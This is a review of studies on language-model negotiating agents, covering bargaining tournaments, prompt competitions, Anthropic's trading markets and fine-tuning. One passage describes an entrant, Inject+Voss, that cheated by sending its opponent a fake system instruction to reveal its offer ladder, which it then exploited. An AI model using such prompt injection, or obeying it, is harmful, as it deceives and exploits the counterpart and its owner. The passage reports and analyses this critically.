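A program can also learn its offers from data, without learning any language. In *The Science of the Deal* (2022), Etan Green and Barry Plunkett trained a neural network by reinforcement learning to bargain over eBay listings that invite offers. As a buyer, it made lower opening offers than people and bargained longer. Simple strategies derived from the network bought more items than human buyers did, and at lower prices.

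Like o3 in the five-model tournament, the network opened ambitiously without losing deals, perhaps because it kept coming back with better bids.

As a seller, the network rejected most first offers, especially generous ones. A buyer who asks for only a small discount is probably willing to pay more, and human buyers often paid the full list price after a rejection. Green and Plunkett (2023) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that simple tactics like this account for most of the gains.

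Training the bargaining network required millions of practice negotiations, so Green and Plunkett used simulated eBay users instead of eBay itself. They built the simulation by first training another network to predict how real users behave. Each side could make at most three offers, and the data recorded whether an offer came with a message but not what the message said. The bargaining network's advantage over real people therefore depends on how accurate the simulation is, particularly where a friendly or rude message would have changed the reply.

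### Three coded players against seven models

In *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026), language models and handwritten programs play a version of the 1985 card game *Kuhhandel*, in which four players collect sets of matching animals. Players buy animals at auction. They can also challenge an opponent for an animal they both own by making a face-down offer, which may be a bluff containing no money. The opponent either takes the offer unseen and gives up the animal, or makes a hidden counter-offer, and the higher offer wins. The players can't talk to each other.

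Müller and Müller chose seven models for their low cost and ran them at low reasoning effort, without strategic advice. The models played 242 games. In 70 they played each other, and in 172 one model faced three coded players. The ratings below come from 98 of the 242 games, and the last column comes from the games against coded players. A player as good as its three opponents would win 25% of the time.

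| Player | Rating | Wins against coded players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1 | 67.9% |
| TrackerAgent (coded) | 28.7 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28.0 | 50.0% |
| SetRaceAgent (coded) | 27.3 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4 | 1 game of 4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 23.9 | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 22.6 | 14.3% |
| EconomyAgent (coded) | 22.1 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.8 | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.5 | 0% |

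TrackerAgent outranked six of the seven models and SetRaceAgent outranked five. Some of these leads are too small to trust, because the coded players' ratings are based on only 28 games. In the larger set of games against coded players, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite both had higher average scores than all three coded players. The leads over DeepSeek, GPT-5.4 Nano, Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite are much clearer.

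TrackerAgent remembers every card and payment it has seen, estimates how much money each opponent has, and bids just above that. The models received the same information as text but didn't use it as well. The programs also had the advantage of exact numbers, so their results partly reflect reliable memory and arithmetic.

Müller and Müller attribute success to strategic coherence, above all to how many points a player earns per coin spent. But points decide who wins, so higher-ranked players would tend to do better on this measure whatever the reason for their success. The paper also says that coded players avoid failures such as raising their own bids, but its figures show the coded player TrackerAgent doing this in 59% of its bids and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 5%.

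The coded players were not especially good at the hidden-offer challenge, the part of the game closest to haggling. When a challenge led to a counter-offer, TrackerAgent and SetRaceAgent won by paying four to five times what they needed to. Haiku and GPT-5.4 Nano, which both finished near the bottom, paid about two and a half times what they needed to. The programs probably won the game by making better choices about which animals to pursue, so *Cattle Trade* is weaker evidence about bargaining than about managing money over a long game.

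It also gives some support to the other side of the scale debate. The models' order in the game has a rank correlation of 0.93 with their order in LMArena's human preference rankings, calculated from the published ratings. The correlation with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark tests, is only 0.26 for the six models listed. However, the index tested several of them with more reasoning than they had in the game.

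### How far the argument from simple rules goes

These experiments show that good play in a narrow, fixed game needs very little scale, but scale may still help a model that has to find its own strategy. The rule in OG-Narrator applies what Xia and colleagues had already learned from studying failed negotiations, and applying that lesson is much easier than discovering it.

A fixed rule is also easy to exploit once the other side has learned it. The rule for buying the bicycle eventually offers the full $100, so a seller who recognised it would refuse every earlier bid and take the entire surplus. The halfway rule from He et al. has a different weakness, because each extra $10 the seller asks for adds $5 to the buyer's next bid. In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) found that trained networks learn to exploit opponents whose offers depend only on the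 time elapsed.

A chess program can learn by playing itself until its strategy holds up against any opponent. Green and Plunkett point out that self-play doesn't guarantee this in bargaining, where both sides can lose by failing to agree. The stubborn bargainer's strategy, for example, worked against its practice partner but failed with people.

Rules written for negotiating a price also don't carry over to negotiations with several issues. When He and colleagues moved from Craigslist to a game of dividing books, hats and balls, they had to write new rules that estimated what the partner valued. The new program only matched its human partners, with 5.2 points each, while the Craigslist version had beaten them on price. A sale with ten terms, like the car negotiations between copies of Qwen3, would need even more rules.

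Stronger models have largely caught up with the simplest programs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite won none of its games against the coded players in *Cattle Trade*, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, its successor in the same low-cost range, won half. In Zhang and colleagues' *TERMS-Bench*, the simple program beat GPT-4o-mini but finished far behind Claude Opus 4.6. A program that conceded more slowly might have been harder to beat.

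Programs tuned to a particular market are tougher opponents. In de Avila-Armenta and colleagues' freight market, the best handwritten carrier and the best carrier trained by machine learning both dominated the language models, even though the software gave the language models their exact price limits and blocked illegal offers. Leading commercial models were not included in that market and might do better against such programs.

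## Prompting experiments with the model held fixed

A rule like OG-Narrator's sets the price for the model, while instructions still let the model choose it. Instructions are also often the only thing a company can change about the model it uses. If every agent runs on the same model and only the instructions differ, any difference in results beyond chance must come from the instructions.

### Hundreds of prompts for one small model

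*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind, a competition run from MIT. Over two rounds, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for 451 agents, which took part in 180,098 negotiations. Some entrants had never studied negotiation or used AI, and others had extensive experience of both.

Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers chose it partly for its cost: a thousand negotiations over a chair cost $0.39 with this model and $4.89 with the larger GPT-4o. In pilot tests, it also followed complicated prompts closely, especially at a low temperature, which makes a model's output less random. They set the temperature to 0.20 so that an agent's play would reflect its author's instructions.

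Entrants practised on the sale of a lamp and later on a rental contract with several issues. In the final round, the agents negotiated over a chair, a rental contract and a job, and each agent met every other agent twice. The same prompt had to work for every role. The researchers scored agents on the value they claimed, the value they created, the impression they left on the other side and the number of messages they needed.

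This competition is a much cleaner test of strategy than a tournament between models, where the effect of o3's high opening offers can't be separated from the effects of its other traits. Here all the agents had the same knowledge, arithmetic and command of language, and they faced the same opponents. But the competition can't show whether scale matters, because scale never varied.

### Warm prompts and dominant prompts

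GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and dominance (firmness and assertiveness). The researchers then related these ratings to the results.

| Type of prompt and outcome | All negotiations | Completed deals only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warmer: own points, several issues | More | Fewer |
| Warmer: total value created | More | No clear effect |
| More dominant: own points, several issues | No clear effect | More |
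| More dominant: value claimed on price | More | More |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, even though each multi-issue deal earned them fewer points. A failed multi-issue negotiation earned 500 points. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal 95% of the time and averages 1,900 points per deal, while a cold agent reaches a deal only 80% of the time and averages 2,000. The warm agent then averages 1,830 points per negotiation, and the cold one 1,700.

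The size of this advantage probably depends on the model. In *TERMS-Bench*, GPT-4o-mini missed many worthwhile deals, while most of the stronger models missed almost none. A prompt that prevents breakdowns helps a model that often breaks off talks, but does little for one that nearly always reaches a deal. For the second kind of model, the last column of the table may be the better guide, and it favours dominance.

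The entrants also chose how warm to make their prompts, so these results are correlations. People who wrote warm prompts may have written more careful ones too. Adding warm sentences to a random half of the prompts would have separated the effect of warmth from the effect of care.

### What the best prompts did

The overall winner was an agent called NegoMate, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), which marked the study's publication in PNAS. NegoMate's author had it prepare in writing before each negotiation. It worked out its role and goals, ranked the issues, set a walkaway point, considered what the other side might want and chose tactics, without revealing its notes. Vaccaro and colleagues report that an agent, evidently the same one, earned the most points in multi-issue negotiations, ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and came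 second for the impression it left.

NegoMate's success comes partly from extra reasoning. GPT-4o-mini doesn't reason privately unless asked, so the prompt added this reasoning as well as a strategy. Newer models that reason by default might already do much of this preparation and gain less from the same prompt.

Another agent, Inject+Voss, was among the best at claiming value because it cheated with prompt injection, which means slipping commands into text that a model should treat only as conversation. It sent the other agent what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from an opening bid to a final one, and promised that the answers "will not be visible to me". If the other agent later proposed anything worse than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked, "How am I supposed to do that?" The result shows that a prompt can greatly increase the value an agent claims, but this trick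 depends on an opponent that obeys fake commands, and every opponent in the competition was the same small model. Inject+Voss also ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left, which lowered its overall standing.

Two other entries show how warmth and dominance can combine. The prompt for The Art of the Deal called for ruthless tactics with no regard for fairness, and other agents often walked away. Therapist 2.0 had instructions to build rapport above all else and then use whatever it learned to get "every drop of value". It reached deals, claimed a good share and left the other side satisfied.

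### Which models could use a critic's advice

The competition shows what different prompts do for one model. Early evidence on whether one prompt does the same for different models comes from *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (Fu, Khot and colleagues, 2023), in which models bargained over a balloon. The seller always opened at $20 and the buyer at $10. After each game, another copy of the player's model read the conversation and wrote three suggestions. The player then tried again with the suggestions and its past games in its prompt, while its opponent, always GPT-3.5 Turbo, started afresh.

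The weakest models did not benefit from the critic's feedback. Cohere's model didn't understand the game, and as a seller it turned down $10 and then accepted $8. AI21's Jurassic-2 understood the rules but repeated its earlier moves whatever the critic suggested.

Among the models that could play, feedback helped the two weaker ones, Claude Instant and GPT-3.5 Turbo, more as sellers than as buyers. As buyers, they lowered the average price by only $0.20 and $0.50 after feedback, while the stronger Claude 1.3 and GPT-4 lowered it by $1.20 and $3.00. As sellers, Claude Instant raised the average price by $1.24 and GPT-3.5 Turbo by $0.77. Claude Instant may have gained more because it started from a lower price. With repeated feedback, GPT-4 kept improving for five rounds, while Claude Instant improved for one at most.

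The quality of the critic doesn't seem to explain the differences. A weak player had an equally weak critic, which might have held it back, but Fu and colleagues also gave the sellers suggestions picked at random from ten written by people, and the gains were similar, from $0.57 to $1.59. Buying may have been harder. Since the opening prices were fixed, a player couldn't improve by opening more ambitiously, only by holding its position better over the following turns.

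Better prices also came with more failed negotiations, especially for sellers. Fu and colleagues scored only the price of completed deals, so some of the improvement would disappear if failures counted as zero. These models are long out of date, but the pattern suggests a hypothesis to test on newer ones: a prompt can supply a plan, but the model still has to carry it out for several turns against someone who is pushing back.

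### Giving the buyer its own scoring formula

Oh and colleagues tested a different kind of help on eleven models. They gave the buyer the formula for the study's MERIT score, a weighted sum of surplus share, price reduction and match with the desired item. The buyer has to estimate its own score in private reasoning as it negotiates. They call this feedback, although nobody tells the buyer how well it is doing after each move.

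Take a camera that the seller lists at $550 and the buyer can pay up to $500 for. The buyer first guesses what the camera cost the seller, say $400. Buying at $450 would then capture half of the zone and bring the price two-thirds of the way from $550 down to cost. The score would be

1.01 × 0.50 + 0.88 × 0.67 + 1.10 ≈ 2.20.

If the buyer guesses a cost of $350 instead, the same purchase captures only a third of the zone and scores about 1.88. The instructions tell the buyer to assume the lowest realistic cost, which makes an acceptable deal look mediocre and gives the buyer a reason to keep bargaining. After each reply from the seller, the buyer revises its guess and recalculates.

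The formula raised the score of every model. The table covers ten of the buyers in markets with one product. The last column again shows only the part of the score that depends on price, calculated from the published scores and deal rates. The first four models faced a Gemini 1.5 Pro seller and the other six faced DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Buyer | Score without formula | Score with formula | Gain | Gain from price alone |
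| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.35 | 1.84 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.25 | 1.51 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.14 | 1.45 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.42 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.87 | 2.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.85 | 2.03 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.68 | 1.88 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.46 | 1.78 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
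| gpt-oss-20b | 1.33 | 1.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.32 | 1.39 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

GPT-4o, the eleventh buyer, had the largest total gain, from 1.13 to 1.66.

Oh and colleagues say that stronger models make better use of the formula. The final scores roughly fit that claim, but the gains fit it less well. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash gained the same amount in total and differ only in the last column, because Flash gained mostly by closing more deals, while Pro also got much better prices. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash gained less than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they had started far ahead of it.

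The most informative comparison is between Sonnet and the two gpt-oss models. Without the formula, all three earned between 0.33 and 0.35 points from price, so they had about equal room to improve. Given the same instructions and the same seller, Sonnet then improved about five times as much as either gpt-oss model. We would expect this if carrying out a plan takes general ability. But the comparison covers only three models from two companies, and Sonnet may just be more willing to follow instructions to bargain hard.

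Earlier results that Oh and colleagues published in 2025 were similarly mixed. GPT-4o gained 0.50 points, GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.39 and GPT-4o mini only 0.05. The researchers emphasised that the formula moved GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, past both versions of GPT-4o. In the revised results, GPT-3.5 Turbo with the formula remains behind GPT-4o with the formula.

The exact formula may not matter much. Oh and colleagues replaced it with three questions for the buyer to consider before each move: what the seller's lowest price might be, how flexible the seller seems, and how the seller would react to the next offer. GPT-4o's score in the single-product market rose from 1.12 to 1.64 with the questions and to 1.61 with the formula. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 1.71 to 1.83 with the questions and to 1.76 with the formula. Most of the benefit seems to come from thinking about the seller's position. In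 a sample of ten negotiations, when GPT-4o had the formula, about a quarter of its private sentences mentioned the seller's costs, profits or likely moves, compared with one sentence in 48 without it.

This result is more encouraging than the one from the car negotiations, probably because a guess about the seller's cost is easier to act on than a list of priorities.

A model given instructions can also miss much of the available profit. With the formula, Sonnet's average profit per attempt rose from $6.10 to $19.60. When OG-Narrator's fixed rule set Sonnet's prices instead, the profit was $40.60, even though a third of the negotiations failed. This shows that the seller would accept much lower prices than Sonnet was asking for, even with the formula. The rule isn't a better method in general, since it did worse than the formula for GPT-5.1 and much worse for DeepSeek-V3.2.

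### Planning aids for thirteen models

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite relationship between ability and gains. They gave thirteen models two aids in negotiations adapted from business-school courses. The first had the model keep track of the negotiation and infer what the other side wanted. The second had it set goals and choose tactics for each round.

In one exercise, two copies of a model negotiated several terms of a job offer. Each pair's score was the fraction of the maximum joint gain it achieved. Twenty-three pairs of business students averaged 0.874.

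| Model | Without aids | With aids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 |
| Grok-3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.842 | 0.934 |
| ERNIE-4.5 | 0.814 | 0.891 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

The aids raised Grok-3 to the level of GPT-5, which gained almost nothing. GPT-5 had little room to improve because it was already near the maximum of 1, but it closed only a quarter of its gap to that maximum, while Grok-3 closed about three-quarters. GPT-5 may already have been doing most of what the aids are meant to make a model do.

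When different models negotiated with each other over several issues, the aids again helped the lower-ranked ones catch up. ERNIE-4.5 rose from twelfth to seventh and Grok-3 mini from eleventh to eighth. In a negotiation over price alone, GPT-5 still led, but by a smaller margin.

These results are compatible with Fu and colleagues' because Zhu, Cui and colleagues started with 326 models and kept only those that could reliably complete a multi-issue deal and walk away when no deal was worthwhile. Models like Cohere's from 2023, which couldn't follow the rules, would not have passed. Prompting probably helps most when a model can carry out the advice but doesn't do so unprompted. This would include Sonnet 4.5 in Oh and colleagues' study and Claude Opus 4.5 here, both capable models that started with mediocre results. Prompting probably does little for models that are too weak to carry out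 the advice or that already follow it.

The type of negotiation also matters. The aids narrowed the gap between the best and worst of the eight models from 0.21 to 0.11. With Oh and colleagues' formula, the gap between their six newer buyers grew from 0.55 to 0.64. Many models can reach the ceiling on finding a good joint deal if they have help, but no buyer came close to the maximum score on price. If this pattern holds more widely, good instructions can make up for a weaker model when the task is to create value, but less so when the task is to claim value.

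An exception is Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations, where written plans didn't make deals more efficient. This may be because those plans only paired a concession with a demand, whereas the planning aids also made the model work out the other side's preferences. But some of Cosentino's agents already had those preferences in their prompt, and neither study varied the kind of plan enough to explain the difference.

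### Whether the gains survive a change of opponent

The competition was a fairly hard test of whether a prompt works on opponents other than the one its author practised against. Agents in the final met nearly 200 unfamiliar prompts and negotiated over a chair and a job that entrants hadn't practised with, and NegoMate did well. But every prompt ran on the same model, and an opponent that accepts fewer bad offers or ignores fake commands might have changed the ranking.

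Oh and colleagues' formula worked with both of their sellers, one from Google and one from DeepSeek. But each buyer faced only one of them, and neither seller had a comparable formula. Fu and colleagues gave feedback to only one side and used a single opponent that kept no memory of earlier games. In both studies, the gain on price is therefore an advantage over an unaided counterpart. If both sides had the help, much of the gain could cancel out.

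PieArena's aided tournament gave every model the aids, and the weaker models still moved up the ranking. This is the best evidence here that instructions change relative bargaining strength and don't just help a model exploit an unprepared opponent.

How specific the instructions are may also matter. Bergemann and colleagues' five models all received the same general advice but opened at very different prices. In Anthropic's markets, where agents traded for people, users' instructions had little effect. The prompts that worked best told the model to do something specific before each offer, such as estimating the seller's cost.

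## Markets where agents traded for people

Someone who wants an agent to get better deals can write better instructions or pay for a better model. Prompting experiments hold the model fixed, so they can't show which matters more. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run two markets in which employees' agents traded real belongings using different models and instructions. In both, it found that the model made more difference than the instructions. Three economists who had people write instructions for bargaining agents found that the results depended a lot on who wrote them.

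Anthropic was testing its own products on its own staff, and it benefits commercially if a more capable model earns its users more money. But it published the results that showed no clear effect as well as those that did, so readers can check how far the figures support its conclusions.

### Four copies of one market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week experiment in December 2025 in which 69 employees in San Francisco let Claude buy and sell for them. Each participant had $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers shaped the agent's instructions. The agents then traded in a channel on Slack, a workplace chat program. Each turn went to an agent chosen at random, which could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents bargained in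 ordinary language, and the participants couldn't step in.

In the tournaments described earlier, each model had one counterpart and either reached a deal with it or failed. An agent on Slack could drop one buyer for another, so part of the task was finding the right person to trade with.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later met to hand over the goods. Participants didn't know which market was real or how the markets differed until they had answered a survey.

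In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed 2.07 more deals on average than people with Haiku, a big difference given that the average participant made about 5.7 deals per market. Some of the extra deals were probably ones Haiku users would otherwise have made, since a lamp that one agent buys is no longer available to the others. The real market's 186 deals were slightly fewer than the average of 199 in the other three, one of which was also all-Opus, so there is no sign that giving everybody the better model increases trade.

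### Comparing each item with itself

Comparing the average prices that Opus and Haiku obtained would be misleading, because a snowboard costs more than a mug whoever sells it. Anthropic dealt with this by using fixed effects, a statistical method that compares each item only with itself. Suppose three items sold as follows:

| Item | Price with Opus selling | Price with Haiku selling | Difference |
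| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lamp | $22 | $18 | $4 |
| Mug | $7 | $5 | $2 |
| Guitar | $60 | No sale | – |

The average price is $29.67 for Opus and $11.50 for Haiku, but most of that gap comes from the guitar. A fixed-effects analysis compares each price with a baseline for that item, which is $20 for the lamp and $6 for the mug. Opus got $2 more than the baseline for the lamp and $1 more for the mug, while Haiku got $2 and $1 less, so Opus's average advantage is $3. The guitar sold only once, so it doesn't affect this estimate.

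The analysis of deal counts used the same method with a baseline for each person. Each participant kept the same belongings, tastes and instructions in every market, so these could not cause a difference between the models.

For prices, Anthropic estimated an equation of this form:

price = item's baseline + market's baseline + a × (seller has Opus) + b × (buyer has Opus)

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The analysis covered all 782 deals from the four markets, although only the 161 items that sold at least twice could be used to estimate the model's effect on price. Anthropic estimated a at $2.68 and b at −$2.45, so Opus got more when selling and paid less when buying. The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so the seller's gain was about 13% of the mean.

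The next table adds up the two estimates for each pairing, relative to a sale between two Haiku agents.

| Seller | Haiku buying | Opus buying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku | $0 | −$2.45 |
| Opus | +$2.68 | +$0.23 |

If both sides switch to Opus, the price rises by only 23 cents. A user gains from having a better model than the other side, so this gain would shrink as more people adopted the better model.

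Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 difference is more than twice the buyer effect in the equation, most likely because the two groups of buyers bought different things. Fixed effects are meant to correct for this problem.

A simpler comparison produced a similar result. In the two mixed markets, 44 items sold once with an Opus seller and once with a Haiku seller, and Opus sold them for $3.64 more on average. An item was also 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell with Opus, but this difference was not quite statistically significant.

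Although Anthropic assigned the models at random, the agents chose their own trading partners. Anthropic acknowledges that its price estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. An agent that finds the most eager buyer can get a higher price without bargaining any harder. The owner still benefits, but only part of the gain would be evidence of negotiation skill.

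### How Opus got more for the same things

In one of Anthropic's examples, Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 and Haiku sold the same one for $35. Opus asked for $60, and several interested buyers bid the price up. Haiku asked for $40 and came down. The owner's instructions were the same both times, so the models must have chosen the different opening prices themselves. The better model seems to have earned more because it chose a better strategy, a higher opening price, but one example can't show how often that happened.

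Opus didn't always bargain shrewdly. It sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, compared with $38 for Haiku, but the Opus agent buying it had opened by saying it could spend up to $100. The seller asked for $75, the buyer offered $55, and they split the difference. Given the buyer's stated budget, the seller might have held out for more.

Anthropic compares its results to those of Zhu and colleagues, who found that larger Qwen models bargained better. Haiku is smaller than Opus, but their training may also differ. Project Deal therefore measures what a user gains from a more capable model, but not how much of that gain comes from size.

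### Whether users noticed

The survey asked participants to rank what they had bought and sold in each of the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), the average fairness rating was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Satisfaction was 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

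Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might be losing money without realising it. That is plausible, but the survey was too small to show that participants had no preference. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. Even if 61% of all users preferred Opus, as in this sample, a survey of 28 people would give a significant result only about one time in six.

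The amounts were also small. The better model was worth roughly $2.50 a deal, or about $14 over a typical participant's trades, and people may have cared more about which things they ended up with. But these participants could compare the results of all four markets, while an ordinary customer sees only their own agent's deals and would find a disadvantage of this size even harder to spot.

### Friendly and aggressive instructions

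Participants gave their agents different instructions. One wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler" because the other traders were coworkers. Another told Claude to negotiate hard and "lowball at first". Claude later identified from the interviews which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining, and Anthropic compared their results with everyone else's.

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic controlled for asking price, the advantage fell to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive sellers weren't significantly more likely to sell an item, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

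Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered much more than the instructions. The table compares the two effects, with approximate 95% confidence intervals in brackets. These intervals are calculated from Anthropic's estimates and p-values.

| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points (−0.2 to +13.5) | +5.2 points (−7.7 to +18.1) |
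| Price a seller gets | +$2.68 (+$0.26 to +$5.10) | +$0.95 (−$0.76 to +$2.66) |
| Price a buyer pays | −$2.45 (−$4.42 to −$0.48) | +$0.56 (−$3.33 to +$4.45) |

These figures are weak evidence that instructions don't matter. Aggressive instructions might have saved a buyer as much as $3.33 per item, more than the estimated saving from Opus. The estimated effects on the chance of a sale are nearly the same. The middle row needs extra caution because Anthropic's footnote describes the outcome for aggressive sellers as a fraction of the gap between asking and minimum prices, but gives the effect in dollars.

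The instruction estimates are imprecise because each person's instructions stayed the same in all four markets. Anthropic could compare the same seller using Opus and Haiku, but not the same seller using aggressive and friendly instructions. It had to compare different people, who owned different things and valued them differently. Anthropic did not assign the instructions at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

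Controlling for asking prices also raises a problem, because an asking price is itself an instruction. An owner who tells an agent to ask for $60 instead of $40 is supplying the kind of opening price that distinguished Opus from Haiku in the ruby sale. The adjustment is right if aggressive people owned more valuable things, but if they asked for more because they were aggressive, it removes part of the effect Anthropic wanted to measure. These explanations are hard to distinguish from the data because every item had the same owner throughout.

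Errors in Claude's labels may also have made the effect look smaller. If aggressive instructions save a buyer $2.45 but a fifth of the people in each group are mislabelled, the group labelled aggressive is 80% aggressive and the other group is 20% aggressive. The measured saving is then 60% of the true one, or $1.47.

Anthropic doubts that the agents were simply bad at following instructions. One participant asked for "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and his agent stayed in character across listings. But talking like a cowboy only requires different wording, whereas bargaining aggressively requires making different offers and sticking to them when the other side objects. "Negotiate hard" also leaves the model to decide what that involves, while the prompts that worked best in other experiments were more specific.

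The setting may also have weakened any effect. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive, and the traders were volunteers selling to colleagues. One agent offered a free day with its owner's dog. Tough bargaining gains less when many sellers mainly want to get rid of things they don't need, and a hard bargainer faces fewer other hard bargainers.

### A second market, with books

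Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) was a more controlled sequel in which employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away. After a short chat about what they liked to read, each participant sent a Claude agent to an open trading floor to haggle with the others. The aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy.

Participants also ranked ten books, which allowed Anthropic to check how well the agents predicted their tastes. After a five-minute chat, the typical agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the agent still got about four in ten pairs wrong.

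Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about their owners. Something similar had happened in Project Deal, where an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Better bargaining can't fix that kind of mistake, and might even make the agent more likely to get the wrong item.

The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did.

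This is stronger evidence than Project Deal's on the same question. Anthropic changed the instructions itself and observed the same trading floor under different sets, so differences between friendly and aggressive people no longer distort the comparison. Running each floor many times also averages out the luck of which agents meet. But the repeated runs don't add new people or books, so the result could still depend on this group of employees and what they brought.

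The finding also covers only negotiating results. Instructions can tell an agent what its owner wants as well as how to bargain, and Project Swap's main shortcoming was that its agents lacked information about what their owners wanted. An owner who describes their tastes more fully might gain more than one who switches models, even if advice on haggling makes little difference.

### When the author of the instructions matters

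In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) studied a market in which people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf, and compared the results with negotiations between people in the same setting. The agents' results were, if anything, more spread out than the people's, whereas they should have been more alike if every agent bargained in much the same way.

To find out where the spread came from, the economists matched agents with different counterparts. A buyer's agent that gets good prices from one seller might just have met a weak seller, but if it gets good prices from many sellers, the advantage must come from the agent. The results depended systematically on who had written the agents' instructions. The author mattered as much as the information and code that agents shared, and often more.

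People's personalities also shaped how their agents behaved. The agents had no access to these people's characteristics, so any influence of personality must have come through the instructions. In their abstract, reproduced by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra call the ability to make an agent pursue one's own goals "machine fluency". They suggest that differences in this ability could become a new source of economic inequality.

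Anthropic acknowledges that Project Deal's result is "somewhat in tension" with these findings. Much of the tension comes from how each study measures differences in instructions. Project Deal reduced each interview to a single label, aggressive or not. Imas and colleagues compared the people who wrote the instructions, so their measure covers everything that makes one person's instructions better than another's, including how clearly they state a goal or a limit. In Project Deal, Claude could have marked two participants as equally aggressive even if their instructions differed greatly in quality.

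Claude also interviewed everyone in Project Deal about their items, prices and preferred style. The interviews may have evened out differences in machine fluency, because Claude could ask for details, such as a minimum price, that some participants would have forgotten to include if they had written their own instructions.

The studies also compared instructions with different things. Anthropic compared them with a switch from its smallest model, Haiku, to its leading one, Opus, which was about the largest change a Claude user could make at the time. Imas and colleagues compared them with the information and code that the agents shared. The skill of the person writing the instructions could easily matter more than that shared information and code, yet less than the gap between Opus and Haiku.

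Whether the model or the instructions matter more may depend on which models and instructions are being compared. In Oh and colleagues' results for single products, a user of gpt-oss-120b would gain far more by switching to GPT-5.1 than by adding the scoring formula, while a user of DeepSeek-V3.2 would gain slightly more from the formula.

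## Fine-tuning a single model to bargain

A company can rewrite an agent's instructions, pay for a better model, or train the model it already has. Training leaves the model's size unchanged. After their tournament, Bergemann and colleagues trained two small models, and another group trained a mid-sized model that beat much larger ones.

### Imitation, then practice

Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to reproduce moves from transcripts of DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, bargaining against itself. Each turn in a transcript became a training example, with the conversation so far as the input and R1's next turn as the target output.

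Reinforcement learning came next. The small models bargained against GPT-4.1, as buyer or seller at random, and learned through group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This method compares several attempts at the same negotiation, because a raw score would partly reflect how wide the zone happened to be. It has four steps:

1. The model plays one negotiation eight times, with the same item and the same limits. Its choice of words is partly random, so the attempts differ.
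2. A program gives each attempt a reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. Training makes the words in attempts with a positive advantage slightly more likely, and the words in attempts with a negative advantage slightly less likely.

A cap on each update and a penalty for drifting from the imitation-trained model keep the changes small.

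The reward had four parts. A model could earn half a point each for writing commands the program could read, writing commands that ran, and being consistent, such as never accepting a worse offer than one it had refused. It could earn up to one more point for its share of the surplus.

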